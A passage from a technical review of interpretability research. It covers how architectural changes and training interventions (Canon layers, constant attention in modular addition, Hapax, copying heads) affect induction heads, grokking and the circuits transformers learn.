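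The comparison with standard transformers covers four combinations of model size and training length. Allen-Zhu trained each model at its two best learning rates, and the table gives the better score without and with Canon layers. The last column shows how much less training the Canon model needed to reach the standard model's final MMLU score.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Average of 13 benchmarks | MMLU | Tokens saved |
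|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 1 trillion | 57.7 → 58.9 | 44.5 → 47.0 | 25% |
| 1.3 billion | 2 trillion | 57.7 → 58.7 | 45.5 → 46.8 | 37% |
| 3 billion | 1 trillion | 62.3 → 63.8 | 53.2 → 56.1 | 32% |
| 8 billion | 1 trillion | 66.9 → 67.7 | 60.6 → 62.4 | 28% |

In all four cases, the worse Canon run had a higher average than the better standard run. The baselines were also strong. The standard 8-billion-parameter model scored 2.5 points higher than one Nvidia trained on the same data for the same number of tokens. Allen-Zhu did not repeat runs with different initial weights, because one run of the 8-billion-parameter model cost roughly $100,000.

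The Canon layers increased the number of parameters by only 0.07% to 0.15%. A simple implementation made each training step about 13% slower, so a model that needed 30% fewer tokens would train in only about 20% less time. Allen-Zhu later reduced the slowdown to between 2.1% and 3.3% on a separate model with 4 billion parameters.

Besides adding Canon layers, the Canon models in this comparison apply rotary position encoding, the standard way to represent the distance between tokens in attention, to only a quarter of each head's dimensions. Allen-Zhu reduced the encoding because Canon layers worked better with it reduced in earlier experiments. The results therefore measure the combined design, and some of the gain may come from the reduced position encoding.

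In a simple retrieval test, the model reads the birth years of five people, mixed with unrelated text, and must recall one of them. With 0 or 500 tokens of unrelated text, all the transformers scored at least 99%, with or without Canon layers. With 4,000 tokens, Canon layers raised the 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 39.8% to 93.1%. But at that length, the whole prompt can exceed the 4,096-token context used in training, so the improvement may mostly reflect better handling of long inputs, which Part 4.1 linked to reduced position encoding.

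The large gain on multi-step questions did not reappear either. On two-step questions, most models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of their advantage disappeared when the input included 500 tokens of unrelated text. None of the models had learned to answer these questions reliably, so the test could not show whether Canon layers help large models learn to do so faster.

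Three recurrent architectures provide better evidence that short-range mixing itself is useful. Each already included a short convolution, and Allen-Zhu added Canon layers at the other three points. At 1.3 billion parameters, the benchmark average rose by 2.8 points for gated linear attention, the simplest of the three, and by 1.4 points for Gated DeltaNet, which corrects stored information as it reads. It did not change for Mamba2. Allen-Zhu argues that the more complex designs already provide some of the same mixing. A general improvement in training would not obviously produce this pattern, but it doesn't show which circuits use the mixing.

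According to Allen-Zhu, short convolutions have also spread to much larger open models, including Inkling, with 975 billion parameters, and Marin, with 535 billion. Both models apply them to the outputs of the attention and MLP layers. Inkling also applies them to keys and values, and Marin to keys.

### Why a performance gain does not test how a circuit formed

Neither Xu and colleagues nor Allen-Zhu, in Part 4.2, measured when induction heads formed in their large models. They did not report prefix-matching scores over training or compare losses early and late in the context. Xu and colleagues conclude that the better performance implicitly demonstrates the importance of learning induction heads. This does not follow, since KV shifting can improve a model in other ways, including by making training more stable.

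The reported benchmark results also begin too late to show the circuit forming. The formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted predicts that induction heads form after about 2.6 billion tokens in the standard 2.9-billion-parameter model and about 1.4 billion in Allen-Zhu's standard 8-billion-parameter model. The learning rate was still rising at that point in both runs, so the heads may have formed later than predicted. But even if they took ten times as many tokens to form, they would have formed within the first 6% of training.

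Xu and colleagues report benchmark scores from 340 billion tokens onwards. Allen-Zhu tested the models every 2,000 to 6,000 updates, which is every 13 to 38 billion tokens for models with 8 billion parameters. The entire phase change could happen before the first of these tests.

The size of the saving is also hard to explain by timing alone. At 8 billion parameters, Canon layers saved about 280 billion tokens. If the standard model formed induction heads after 1.4 billion tokens, a Canon model that formed them immediately would be only 1.4 billion tokens ahead. Even if the standard model took ten times as long to form them, the lead would be only 14 billion. Earlier induction heads could explain the whole saving only if they also made the model learn faster for the rest of training, and neither study tested this.

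A test-time ablation could at least show whether the trained models rely on the added route for induction. Xu and colleagues released their 2.9-billion-parameter models, and Allen-Zhu released all 16 transformers, so researchers could remove previous tokens' contribution to the keys and check which predictions get worse.

To study how circuits form, researchers would have to retrain the models, but only for the early part of training. They would need frequent snapshots, prefix-matching scores, and separate losses at tokens 50 and 500. They would also need a control with mixing only in the queries, and the same position encoding in every model. By Allen-Zhu's figures, training on the first 20 billion tokens would take about 800 GPU-hours at 8 billion parameters and 140 at 1.3 billion, each 2% of a full run.

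## Removing content-dependent attention in a model that learns modular addition

Researchers have retrained altered models to study induction heads, and they have done the same with small transformers that learn modular addition. Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number $p$. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 plus 3 is 1. There are only $p^2$ possible questions, so researchers can check a model's answer to every one. They also know in unusual detail how trained models find the answer, so they can test whether a model with a route removed still finds it in the same way.

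### Grokking and numbers on a circle

Small networks often learn modular addition in two steps. They first fit their training examples while doing no better than chance on the others, and only much later start to get the others right. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". In one run described in *ExPLAIND* (2025), a transformer reached nearly perfect training accuracy at about step 800, when test accuracy was still close to zero, and reached 100% test accuracy at step 1,939. Other set-ups produce delays of tens of thousands of steps. The delay also depends on training data being scarce. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trains on only 20% of the pairs and notes that the delay disappears with larger fractions.

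In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer performs the calculation. It places each number on a circle, at an angle that depends on a frequency $k$:

$$E_a = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi k a}{p},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k a}{p}\right)$$

Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and going past a full turn gives the remainder. With $k=1$, consecutive numbers are adjacent on the circle, while a larger $k$ spaces them $k$ places apart. Trained networks use several frequencies $k$ at once.

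### Replacing learned attention with constant attention

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested whether this method depends on learned attention. In an ordinary head, the token $a$ can affect the output at $b$'s position through both its value and its key. Since attention weights multiply values, a head can multiply information about one number by information about the other. Constant attention removes the key's effect but keeps the value's, so it is an architectural knockout of part of a head.

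Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of this intervention with an "attention rate" $\alpha$:

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha) J$$

$M$ is the head's attention pattern after the softmax, and $J$ is a matrix of ones. At $\alpha=1$ the model is an ordinary transformer, and at $\alpha=0$ every token gets the same weight whatever it contains. Because there are two tokens, the total weight rises from 1 to 2 as $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0. This is probably a minor confound, since the model can shrink its value vectors to compensate.

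The models had one layer with four heads and an MLP, and usually a width of 128. They learned addition modulo 59 from 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs. Zhong and colleagues chose a small modulus and a large share of training data to make learning faster, so their experiment shows which algorithm a model learns but provides little evidence about grokking.

Models with learned attention usually used what Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm, which adds the two angles directly. This requires multiplication, because $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$. A head with constant attention can only add the two vectors, and models with such heads used the Pizza algorithm instead.

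The Pizza algorithm finds the midpoint of the two vectors and doubles its angle. If $a$ is at 40° and $b$ at 100°, the midpoint is at 70°, and doubling gives 140°, the angle of the sum. If $b$ is at 280° instead, the midpoint is at 340°. Doubling gives 680°, which is the same direction as 320°, again the correct sum. The MLP can do the doubling with absolute values, because

$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$$

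and the two sides never differ by more than about 0.17.

For a candidate answer $c$ and a single frequency, with $w = 2\pi k/p$, the two algorithms produce these logits:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Both are normally highest when $c$ is the correct answer. The Pizza logit has an extra factor that makes the model's predictions less confident for some input pairs than for others.

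### Blind spots modulo 59

The extra factor is the length of the midpoint vector:

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{59}\left(\cos\frac{\pi k(a+b)}{59},\ \sin\frac{\pi k(a+b)}{59}\right)$$

When two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. At frequency $k=1$, the midpoint of two numbers that differ by 29 is 0.03 from the centre. At $k=2$, the same numbers are almost next to each other, and their midpoint is 0.999 from the centre. A model that uses both frequencies can therefore answer from $k=2$ when $k=1$ fails.

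The constant-attention model that Zhong and colleagues examined most closely relied mainly on frequencies 17, 3 and 44. The formula gives these lengths at the worst differences for each:

| $a-b$ | $k=17$ | $k=3$ | $k=44$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 |

Wherever one frequency is nearly useless, at least one other gives a usable signal. Zhong and colleagues confirmed that the model needs more than one frequency. When they kept only the two largest components of the number vectors, which form one circle, accuracy fell to 32.8%, with errors at particular values of $a-b$. The model also had circles at twice its main frequencies, as in the example with $k=1$ and $k=2$. These contributed little by the end of training and gave only 16.7% accuracy on their own.

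### How the algorithm changes with attention rate and width

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to classify models automatically. Gradient symmetricity compares how small changes to each of the two number vectors affect a logit. It is close to 1 for the Pizza algorithm, which uses only the sum of the two vectors. Distance irrelevance is the typical variation in the correct answer's logit among input pairs with the same difference $a-b$, divided by the variation among all pairs. A low value means that the difference largely determines the logit, as the Pizza formula predicts.

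| | Constant attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the six largest components | 91.4% | 100% |

At a width of 128, models switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as the attention rate increased. Wider models switched at a higher attention rate. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than attention, because an attention weight is a single number however wide the model is. At a width of 1,024, they found a Pizza model even with fully learned attention, after several tries. The ordinary architecture can therefore learn either algorithm, and removing content-dependent attention rules out only the Clock.

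Some of the evidence at $\alpha=0$ follows almost directly from the architecture. If a head can only add the two vectors, the gradients are nearly symmetric whatever the model learns. Zhong and colleagues also prove that any symmetric combination of the sines and cosines of the two numbers contains the factor $\cos(w(a-b)/2)$. The more informative findings are that training still reached perfect accuracy, and that models that could have used either algorithm switched between them at a fairly consistent point.

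These findings also apply to only some of the models. Zhong and colleagues discarded runs that did not reach 100% validation accuracy, and only 34% of their one-layer models arranged the numbers in clear circles. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which they left for future work.

Removing content-dependent attention did not stop the model from doing modular addition, so the task does not require it. Accuracy was unchanged, but the knockout changed how the model's outputs depend on its inputs, so accuracy alone cannot show that the circuit stayed the same.

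### A dispute over whether the algorithms differ

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that constant and learned attention lead to the same algorithm. They downloaded a Clock model and a Pizza model from the 2023 study and examined the inputs to MLP neurons that shared a frequency. In both models these inputs filled a disc, as they would if attention had simply added the vectors. The Clock model's inputs should have formed a circle if its attention had already added the angles.

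They also trained new networks, 703 of each architecture according to their appendix, and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most strongly. With both kinds of attention, these pairs clustered around $a=b$, as expected if neurons treat the two numbers alike. The two distributions were very similar, though the difference was statistically significant. An MLP that received the two vectors side by side, without adding them, produced a very different distribution.

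The new networks don't replicate the original experiment, because they trained on 90% of the pairs with much weaker weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights during training). The learning rate and weight decay also differed between the two kinds of attention. The disc in the original Clock model is harder to dismiss, because Zhong and colleagues trained that model themselves.

However, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared the inputs to the MLP, whereas distance irrelevance describes the final logits, where the 2023 models clearly differed. Both results can be correct if the Clock model also starts by adding vectors but later removes most of the dependence on $a-b$. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), by several of the same researchers, treats the various circuits as versions of one method, which combines partial information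 from several frequencies in roughly the way the Chinese remainder theorem does. Whether a knockout changes "the algorithm" therefore depends on the level of detail at which the circuits are compared, and researchers should choose their measure before training.

### Constraining the residual stream to shorten the delay

More recent experiments alter the architecture to test why grokking takes so long. One explanation concerns the size of the weights. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) proposes that a network first memorises its training data with large weights, and that weight decay then slowly shrinks them until a more general solution takes over. The predicted delay is proportional to

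$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{\lVert\theta_{\text{mem}}\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta_{\text{post}}\rVert^2}$$

where $\gamma$ is the rate of shrinkage and the two norms are the sizes of the weights after memorisation and after generalisation. If memorising did not require larger weights, there would be no delay.

Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, tried to stop the model from using vector size at all. The altered one-layer transformer rescales the residual stream to length 1 after every addition to it, which keeps it on a sphere. It also normalises the output weights and multiplies the logits by a fixed factor of 10. The controls used LayerNorm, a standard operation that also rescales vectors but lets the model learn how large to make them. Each setting used 10 random seeds and 30% of the pairs for training. The table gives the average number of epochs (passes through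 the training data) before the model generalised.

| Task | LayerNorm | Sphere, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113, learning rate 0.0001 | 54,160 | 2,480 |
| Addition modulo 113, learning rate 0.0006 | 7,800 | 820 |
| Multiplication modulo 113 | 28,220 | 2,200 |
| Combining permutations of five objects | 39,900 (8 of 10 runs) | 0 of 10 runs by 100,000 |

The speed-up on addition is about 22-fold at the lower learning rate and 10-fold at the higher one. Raising the learning rate alone makes the LayerNorm model about seven times as fast.

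The permutation task is a control for specificity. The order of two permutations usually matters, and according to Yildirim, networks that learn this task don't represent it with circles. The sphere models fitted the training data but never generalised, which Yildirim takes as evidence that the constraint helps only when it matches the structure of the task. This failure is evidence against the idea that the constraint improves all training. But Yildirim used only one learning rate and logit scale, so it's unclear whether the failure comes from the geometry or from poor tuning.

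Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, separated the parts of this intervention in an experiment with 160 runs. They tested every combination of four changes, with 10 seeds each: keeping the residual stream on the sphere, normalising the output weights, multiplying the logits by 10, and using weight decay. These are the average epochs at which successful runs first exceeded 95% test accuracy, all with weight decay:

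| Output weights normalised | Logit scale | Without sphere | With sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1 | 44,100 (2 of 10 runs) | 4,500 |
| No | 10 | 21,900 | 2,760 |
| Yes | 1 | 24,680 | 660 |
| Yes | 10 | 9,420 | 820 |

With weight decay, the sphere made learning 8 to 37 times as fast. None of the 20 sphere models generalised within 50,000 epochs with neither weight decay nor normalised output weights, so the sphere is not enough by itself. The first column shows that it is not necessary. Hampton and colleagues add that the sphere also changes the size of the vector entering the output layer, so even this experiment cannot separate the effects of geometry and output scale.

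Their other results weaken the claim that a match with the task explains the speed-up. The complete design, with number vectors that started on circles, succeeded in all 10 runs on addition modulo 113 but in none on addition modulo 59, which has the same circular structure. A lack of data may explain these failures, since the smaller task has only about 1,040 training pairs instead of 3,830, but there was no ordinary model for comparison. On addition modulo 113, the design also failed in every run with 10 or more layers, although most ordinary models of that depth succeeded.

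In a further test with two-layer models, all 25 sphere models passed 95% accuracy, taking 1,608 epochs on average, compared with 18,368 for the ordinary models. But at 50,000 epochs, only 20 sphere models were still above 95%, compared with 23 ordinary ones.

### Uniform attention and the delay

Yildirim also tested whether content-dependent attention prolongs memorisation, by giving each of the three input tokens ($a$, $b$ and an equals sign) a weight of one third. All 10 LayerNorm models with uniform attention reached 100% test accuracy within 20,000 epochs. But ordinary LayerNorm models needed only 7,800 epochs at the higher learning rate, so this result alone does not show that the delay disappeared. Yildirim also shows training and test accuracy rising together, but only for one seed. The uniform-attention runs also used a different optimiser setting from the ordinary ones.

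Hampton and colleagues provide better evidence on timing. With uniform attention, all 10 of their ordinary models, which had no sphere or LayerNorm, passed 95% accuracy, taking 4,880 epochs on average. With learned attention, only 2 of 10 did so within 50,000 epochs. Uniform attention made almost no difference to the sphere models, which took about 700 epochs either way.

Yildirim explains the effect by symmetry. Since $a+b=b+a$, a model that cannot distinguish the order of the numbers has fewer ways to memorise individual pairs. But the permutation task suggests that the LayerNorm models could still distinguish order with uniform attention. They reached 99% accuracy on this task, although reversing the order changes the answer for about 94% of pairs. Information about order must have reached the output some other way, perhaps because the model normalises each token's vector after adding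 information about its position.

Not every restriction on attention helps. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (Singh, Misra and Orvieto, 2026) applied LayerNorm to individual paths in a one-layer transformer, with five seeds for each main variant. Normalising only the inputs to the values greatly shortened the delay before generalisation, and normalising the inputs to the MLP shortened it even more. Normalising only the inputs to the queries and keys prevented generalisation within 10,000 epochs. It also made attention more concentrated, which could stop the final position from receiving enough information about both numbers. Uniform attention, by contrast, delivers both numbers equally from the start, and this alone may explain why it helps.

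A model with fixed but unequal attention weights would help distinguish these explanations. It could not adjust its attention to the content, but it would still treat the two numbers differently. If it learned as quickly as the uniform model, symmetry could not be the main reason. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) changes the training objective instead of the architecture and includes another useful control. The intended objective encourages similar internal vectors for pairs with the same sum. The control does the same for pairs with the same difference, a pattern that is equally regular but wrong for addition.

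The faster models may also have learned a different algorithm. Yildirim found that keeping only the five strongest frequencies preserved over 99% of test accuracy in successful models, and Singh, Misra and Orvieto found periodic structure in the number vectors for all four of their main variants. These findings do not distinguish the Clock algorithm from the Pizza algorithm, because both algorithms use circles. Hampton and colleagues did not identify the circuits. According to the 2023 analysis, a model with uniform attention should learn the Pizza algorithm, so it may generalise early because that algorithm is easier to learn rather than because the usual circuit forms sooner. Measuring distance irrelevance throughout training, in models with and without learned attention, would show whether they learn the same algorithm at different speeds.

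## When training finds another route

Models without content-dependent attention still learned modular addition perfectly, using a different algorithm. Such compensation makes it easy to misread a knockout that has no effect on performance.

Suppose a model could perform induction through either of two routes, and ordinary training nearly always produces the first because it is easier to learn. A model trained without the first route would learn the second and perform induction just as well. But ordinary models would still rely on the first route, so switching off induction in them would require disabling that route.

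To interpret such a result, researchers need to ablate the route in an ordinary model and examine what replaced it in the altered one.

Some of the clearest examples come from attempts to stop induction heads from forming without changing the architecture. Researchers have penalised the heads' attention pattern, reset their weights and changed which tokens count towards the loss.

### Penalising an attention pattern

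*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) used a penalty of this kind to study grammar rather than induction. Its model is like BERT, which predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. Early in training, some heads abruptly begin to attend between grammatically related words, and the model's grammatical abilities improve afterwards. When the penalty suppressed this attention, those abilities did not develop normally, so the model evidently found no full substitute.

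However, suppressing syntactic attention only briefly produced a better model than never suppressing it. Chen and colleagues concluded that this attention competes with other useful things the model could learn. If they had penalized it throughout training, they would have seen only the harm.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, asked whether the induction phase change is a similar prerequisite for later in-context abilities. They first tried adding the average prefix-matching score of all heads to the loss:

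$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda \cdot \text{average prefix-matching score}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In one version, they measured the score on repeated random sequences, which they fed to the model separately from the training text. The model learned to avoid the pattern on those sequences but kept using it on ordinary text.

In another version, they measured the score on the training text itself. This lowered the score on both kinds of sequence, but the model still learned to copy random sequences, with its attention shifted one position further along. In the sequence X A B C A, an ordinary induction head at the final A attends to B, while a head in the penalised model would attend to C.

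C's position can still supply the right answer, because a previous-token head copies B into it. The later head would also need to recognise that position, which it could do if an earlier head copied tokens two positions forward and so wrote A there. The attention patterns show that the model could copy without the pattern that usually identifies induction heads, but not whether it used exactly this circuit. An experimenter who checked only the prefix-matching score would have concluded that the penalty had worked.

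### Resetting the heads

Şahin and colleagues also reset a head to random weights whenever its prefix-matching score exceeded 0.3. In a model with 160 million parameters, this produced about three times as many induction heads as ordinary training. When they also reset the optimiser's stored information about those heads, training stalled and prefix-matching scores rose in every head.

The count included only heads with scores above 0.25, so some of the increase may come from heads that stayed just below the reset threshold. Many moderately strong heads could then together do what a few strong ones normally do. Even so, the training data still rewarded copying, and the model kept rebuilding mechanisms for it.

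### Removing the reward for copying

Their main experiment therefore changed the training signal. The method, Hapax, is named after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. It leaves a token out of the loss if that token and the one before it appeared together earlier in the context. In the sequence A B … A B, the second B does not count toward the loss. The model still reads every token, and a repeated token still counts if a different token precedes it.

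Şahin and colleagues trained an ordinary model and a Hapax model, each with 1 billion parameters, on the same 41.7 billion tokens. For the Hapax model, they excluded 31.7% of them from the loss. To test copying, they gave the models sequences of 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 again, and checked whether the models predicted the 25th.

After 5,000 updates, the ordinary model was right 93.7% of the time and the Hapax model 13.3%. A control model that excluded the same number of tokens at random scored 93.5%, so having fewer training targets did not alone cause the loss of copying. The Hapax model's accuracy went from 86% below the ordinary model's at that point to 66% below by the end of training, so it recovered some ability to copy.

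Twelve of the ordinary model's 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with one in the Hapax model. In two further pairs of models, trained from different initial weights and on different hardware, the ordinary models had eight and nine such heads, and the Hapax models had one and two.

Hapax discourages induction as well as removing the reward for copying. A token still counts toward the loss only if it has never followed the preceding token before, so an induction head's prediction is always wrong for the tokens that count. This may explain why six of the Hapax model's ten strongest prefix-matching heads lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary model.

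### What happened to other in-context abilities

Şahin and colleagues mainly tested the models on tasks whose answers cannot simply be copied, which they call abstractive. For example, after seeing several countries paired with their capitals, the model must give the capital of another country. They used 34 such tasks, with five examples in each prompt. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the correct one often appeared among the examples by chance, and they also tested the models with prompts that excluded it.

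| Parameters | Prompts | Ordinary model | Hapax model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Standard | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| 1 billion | Correct answer excluded | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| 2.8 billion | Standard | 23.0% | 25.2% |
| 2.8 billion | Correct answer excluded | 18.4% | 30.3% |

The 2.8-billion-parameter Hapax model did worse on all 28 tasks that required copying from the prompt, but its abstractive abilities survived.

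The results with the correct answer excluded from the examples probably exaggerate Hapax's advantage. Hapax training teaches a model that whatever followed the current token before is unlikely to follow it again. If every example answer comes after the same punctuation mark, the model can use this to rule out the answers it has already seen. This lowers its score when the correct answer is among the examples and raises it when the correct answer is excluded. On a sentiment task, the smaller Hapax model scored 17.4% with standard prompts and 36.8% with the correct answer excluded, while the ordinary model fell from 64.6% to 2.7%.

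Tasks whose answers rarely repeat allow a fairer comparison. On four tasks involving synonyms, antonyms, plurals and past tenses, excluding the correct answer made almost no difference, and the Hapax model averaged about 40%, compared with 30% for the ordinary one. Some of this gap may still come from the ordinary model wrongly copying an example's answer. Performance was also low on many tasks. Both 1-billion-parameter models translated fewer than 7% of words correctly on average, so these experiments provide little evidence about more demanding kinds of in-context learning.

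The abstractive abilities also appeared at about the same time with and without Hapax. In the additional runs, accuracy with the correct answer excluded stayed below 3% until about update 3,000, then rose in both kinds of model. By then, the ordinary models' in-context learning score had peaked, at 0.45 nats around update 1,600. The Hapax models' score stayed near zero until update 1,800 and then became negative. These abilities therefore did not require the phase change.

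The negative score is partly a result of the design, because repeated pairs of tokens become more common as a text goes on and Hapax trains the model to predict them badly. The score is more informative when restricted to tokens that induction could not predict. On those tokens, even the ordinary model's score had no sudden jump, and it did not differ significantly from the Hapax model's. If a general ability to combine heads had caused the phase change, we might expect some of these other predictions to have improved abruptly too.

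The abstractive abilities may have survived because ordinary models don't use the induction circuit for them, or because Hapax models developed a substitute. Şahin and colleagues report evidence for both explanations. In both ordinary and Hapax models, function-vector heads, which carry information about which task the prompt describes, mattered more to these tasks than strong prefix-matching heads did.

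The ordinary model, however, relied more on previous-token heads than the Hapax models did. Removing its two strongest previous-token heads reduced its accuracy almost to zero, while similar ablations did less damage in one kind of Hapax model and less still in the other. Training without the reward for copying apparently produced a solution spread across more components.

### Adding a separate head for copying

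Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, did the reverse, leaving the reward for copying in place and giving the model another way to earn it. They added a copying head beside the output layer. It uses attention to choose earlier positions and predicts the tokens found there. The probability of the next token being $v$ is

$$p(v) = (1-\lambda_t)\,p_{\text{out}}(v) + \lambda_t \sum_{j \le t,\; x_j = v} a_{tj}$$

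where $p_{\text{out}}$ is the ordinary output layer's prediction, $a_{tj}$ is the copying head's attention to position $j$, and $x_j$ is the token there. The model learns to set the weight $\lambda_t$ separately at each position.

The copying head can replace the second half of an induction circuit, but it still depends on the rest of the network. In the sequence X A B C A, it must select the position of B. Its keys come from the network's final vectors, so the vector at that position must contain some information about the preceding A. Previous-token heads should therefore remain useful even if induction heads become less so.

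Godey and Artzi trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, with and without the copying head, on up to 200 billion tokens of educational web text. They gave each model a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence, and counted the heads in the rest of the network with an average induction score above 0.3. When the whole input was 128 tokens long, standard models had 13 to 15 such heads and models with the copying head had 4.

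Copying also improved. With full attention, the model with the copying head predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length tested. On inputs of 2,048 tokens, the standard model had a loss of 13.8 nats, worse than the 10.8 nats it would get by giving every token the same probability. The standard model had more induction heads, but they did not make it better at copying over long distances, even within the 4,096-token context used in training.

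### Whether demand for copying creates induction heads

The simplest explanation for the smaller number of induction heads is that training forms them in response to a need for copying. Once the copying head does much of the copying needed, training other heads to copy improves the model little. The clamping experiments suggested the same thing on a smaller scale, since heads that were weak in the full network learned well when no others were available.

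However, the count does not measure how well the remaining heads perform induction. Godey and Artzi found that models with the copying head usually concentrate induction in a single strong head, so some of the missing heads may have been redundant. The counts also describe only finished models, so they do not show whether fewer heads formed or whether more formed and later disappeared. The second possibility is realistic because Şahin and colleagues saw many induction heads in ordinary models strengthen suddenly and then weaken.

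The copying head also changes how the rest of the network learns. The output layer compresses a training signal about tens of thousands of possible tokens into a much smaller vector. Godey and Artzi found that this compression lost more than 99% of the signal's magnitude in a 135-million-parameter model. The copying head instead chooses among positions in the context, and it preserved up to 85% of the magnitude at early positions. When they stopped this head from sending a training signal to the rest of the network, most of its benefit disappeared.

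So the experiment reduces the demand for copying by other heads and improves the training signal at the same time. Counting induction heads in the version with the blocked signal would help separate these effects. Its copying head could still predict repeated tokens but could not train the rest of the network. If this version also formed few induction heads, lower demand would be the better explanation, provided the copying head worked well enough to reduce the demand.

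The Hapax experiment supports the same explanation, since it changed the reward for copying without adding a component. Şahin and colleagues also describe a third approach, *Patterning* by Wang and Murfet (2026), which weighted some tokens more than others when training a 3-million-parameter model. Depending on the weighting, induction heads formed earlier, later or not at all. These results are strong evidence that the reward for copying influences how many induction heads form and when. They do not show that it is the only influence, since some heads with the induction pattern formed even under Hapax.

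### Competing for the training signal

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) describes mathematically how one solution can hold back another. In the paper's task, a two-layer model must complete a pair of tokens that appeared earlier. It can find the pair in the context by induction, or memorise which tokens usually go together.

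Memorisation is easier to learn and appears first. It then solves many examples by itself, and those examples no longer provide a training signal for induction. Under idealised conditions, the remaining signal is the original signal multiplied by

$$r + (1-r)\,v$$

where $r$ is the share of examples with tokens too rare to memorise, and $v$ is the share of the others in which the context contradicts the memorised pair. If both are 10%, the factor is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$, so the induction circuit receives about a fifth of the signal it would otherwise get. Repeating the relevant pair several times in the context has the opposite effect. In a long context, the signal grows roughly in proportion to the number of repetitions.

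The result assumes that memorisation is already complete, the vocabulary is very large and the value matrices stay fixed during training. It does not cover a separate copying head, but the reasoning suggests why such a head might leave fewer induction heads elsewhere. A component that already predicts the repeated tokens removes much of the training pressure to learn another.

It also suggests that a knockout can affect circuits that do not use the removed route. For instance, preventing a model from memorising pairs should make induction appear sooner, even though the induction circuit has not changed.

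### Three possible induction circuits in one model

Musat and colleagues also trained a three-layer model with one head per layer. An induction circuit needs two heads in different layers, so there are three ways to build one. The researchers varied the initial strength of two connections. The first, written here as $\beta_{12}$, lets the layer-2 head match the current token to information that layer 1 has written. The second, $\beta_{23}$, lets the layer-3 head do the same with information from layer 2.

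| Previous-token head | Induction head | Starting values that favoured this circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Large $\beta_{12}$ and large $\beta_{23}$ |
| Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Larger $\beta_{12}$ |
| Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Large $\beta_{23}$ |

The initial weights determined which circuit won, and a circuit's success depended partly on the initial strength of connections it does not use. The circuit using layers 1 and 3 benefited from a larger initial $\beta_{12}$, and the circuit using layers 1 and 2 needed a large initial $\beta_{23}$.

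Musat and colleagues explain this by competition and cooperation among three circuits. Two of them use layer 1 as the previous-token head, so they can support each other early in training. The third uses layer 2 instead and competes with both. A large $\beta_{23}$ may strengthen the third circuit enough to hold back the one using layers 1 and 3, which allows the one using layers 1 and 2 to win. Their plots of training from 12 sets of initial weights appear to support this account.

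A knockout could test this explanation more directly. If an experimenter held $\beta_{23}$ at zero throughout training, the circuit using layers 2 and 3 could not form. If the explanation is right, some models that would otherwise have used layers 1 and 2 should then use layers 1 and 3. Removing a route could therefore change which circuit a model learns, even if the model would not have ended up using that route.

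All three circuits can solve the task, so identifying the one that training produced requires looking at the weights rather than accuracy. Musat and colleagues describe the weights as a sum of simple operations, such as attending to the previous position or matching a token that a particular head has written. Each circuit uses a different combination of these operations. For a harder task with two successive lookups, the team automated the search for the circuit by keeping only the part of the trained weights that these operations can describe, then removing every operation that made no difference to performance.

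The three-layer model also shows how ablation and knockout can give different results. If training has produced the circuit that uses layers 1 and 2, ablating the layer-2 head would destroy induction in that model. But a model trained from scratch without that head should still learn induction, because layers 1 and 3 are enough.

Initial weights may also influence which heads perform induction in larger models. Şahin and colleagues took the output of an early layer from their partly trained 1-billion-parameter model, where a previous-token head had already formed, and inserted it into the untrained version of the model. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The three highest-scoring heads were also among the top five in the fully trained model. The effect is small, but it suggests that some heads start with a slight tendency towards induction,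 which training then strengthens.

### Induction by position number

The alternatives in the three-layer model use different layers but the same basic method. The mechanism of which Olsson and colleagues saw signs in GPT-2 uses a different method. In the sequence X A B C A, the two methods would work as follows:

| | Previous-token method | Position-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Where the first head writes | Position 3, which holds B | Position 5, the final A |
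| Where it attends | Position 2, immediately before B | Position 2, the earlier A |
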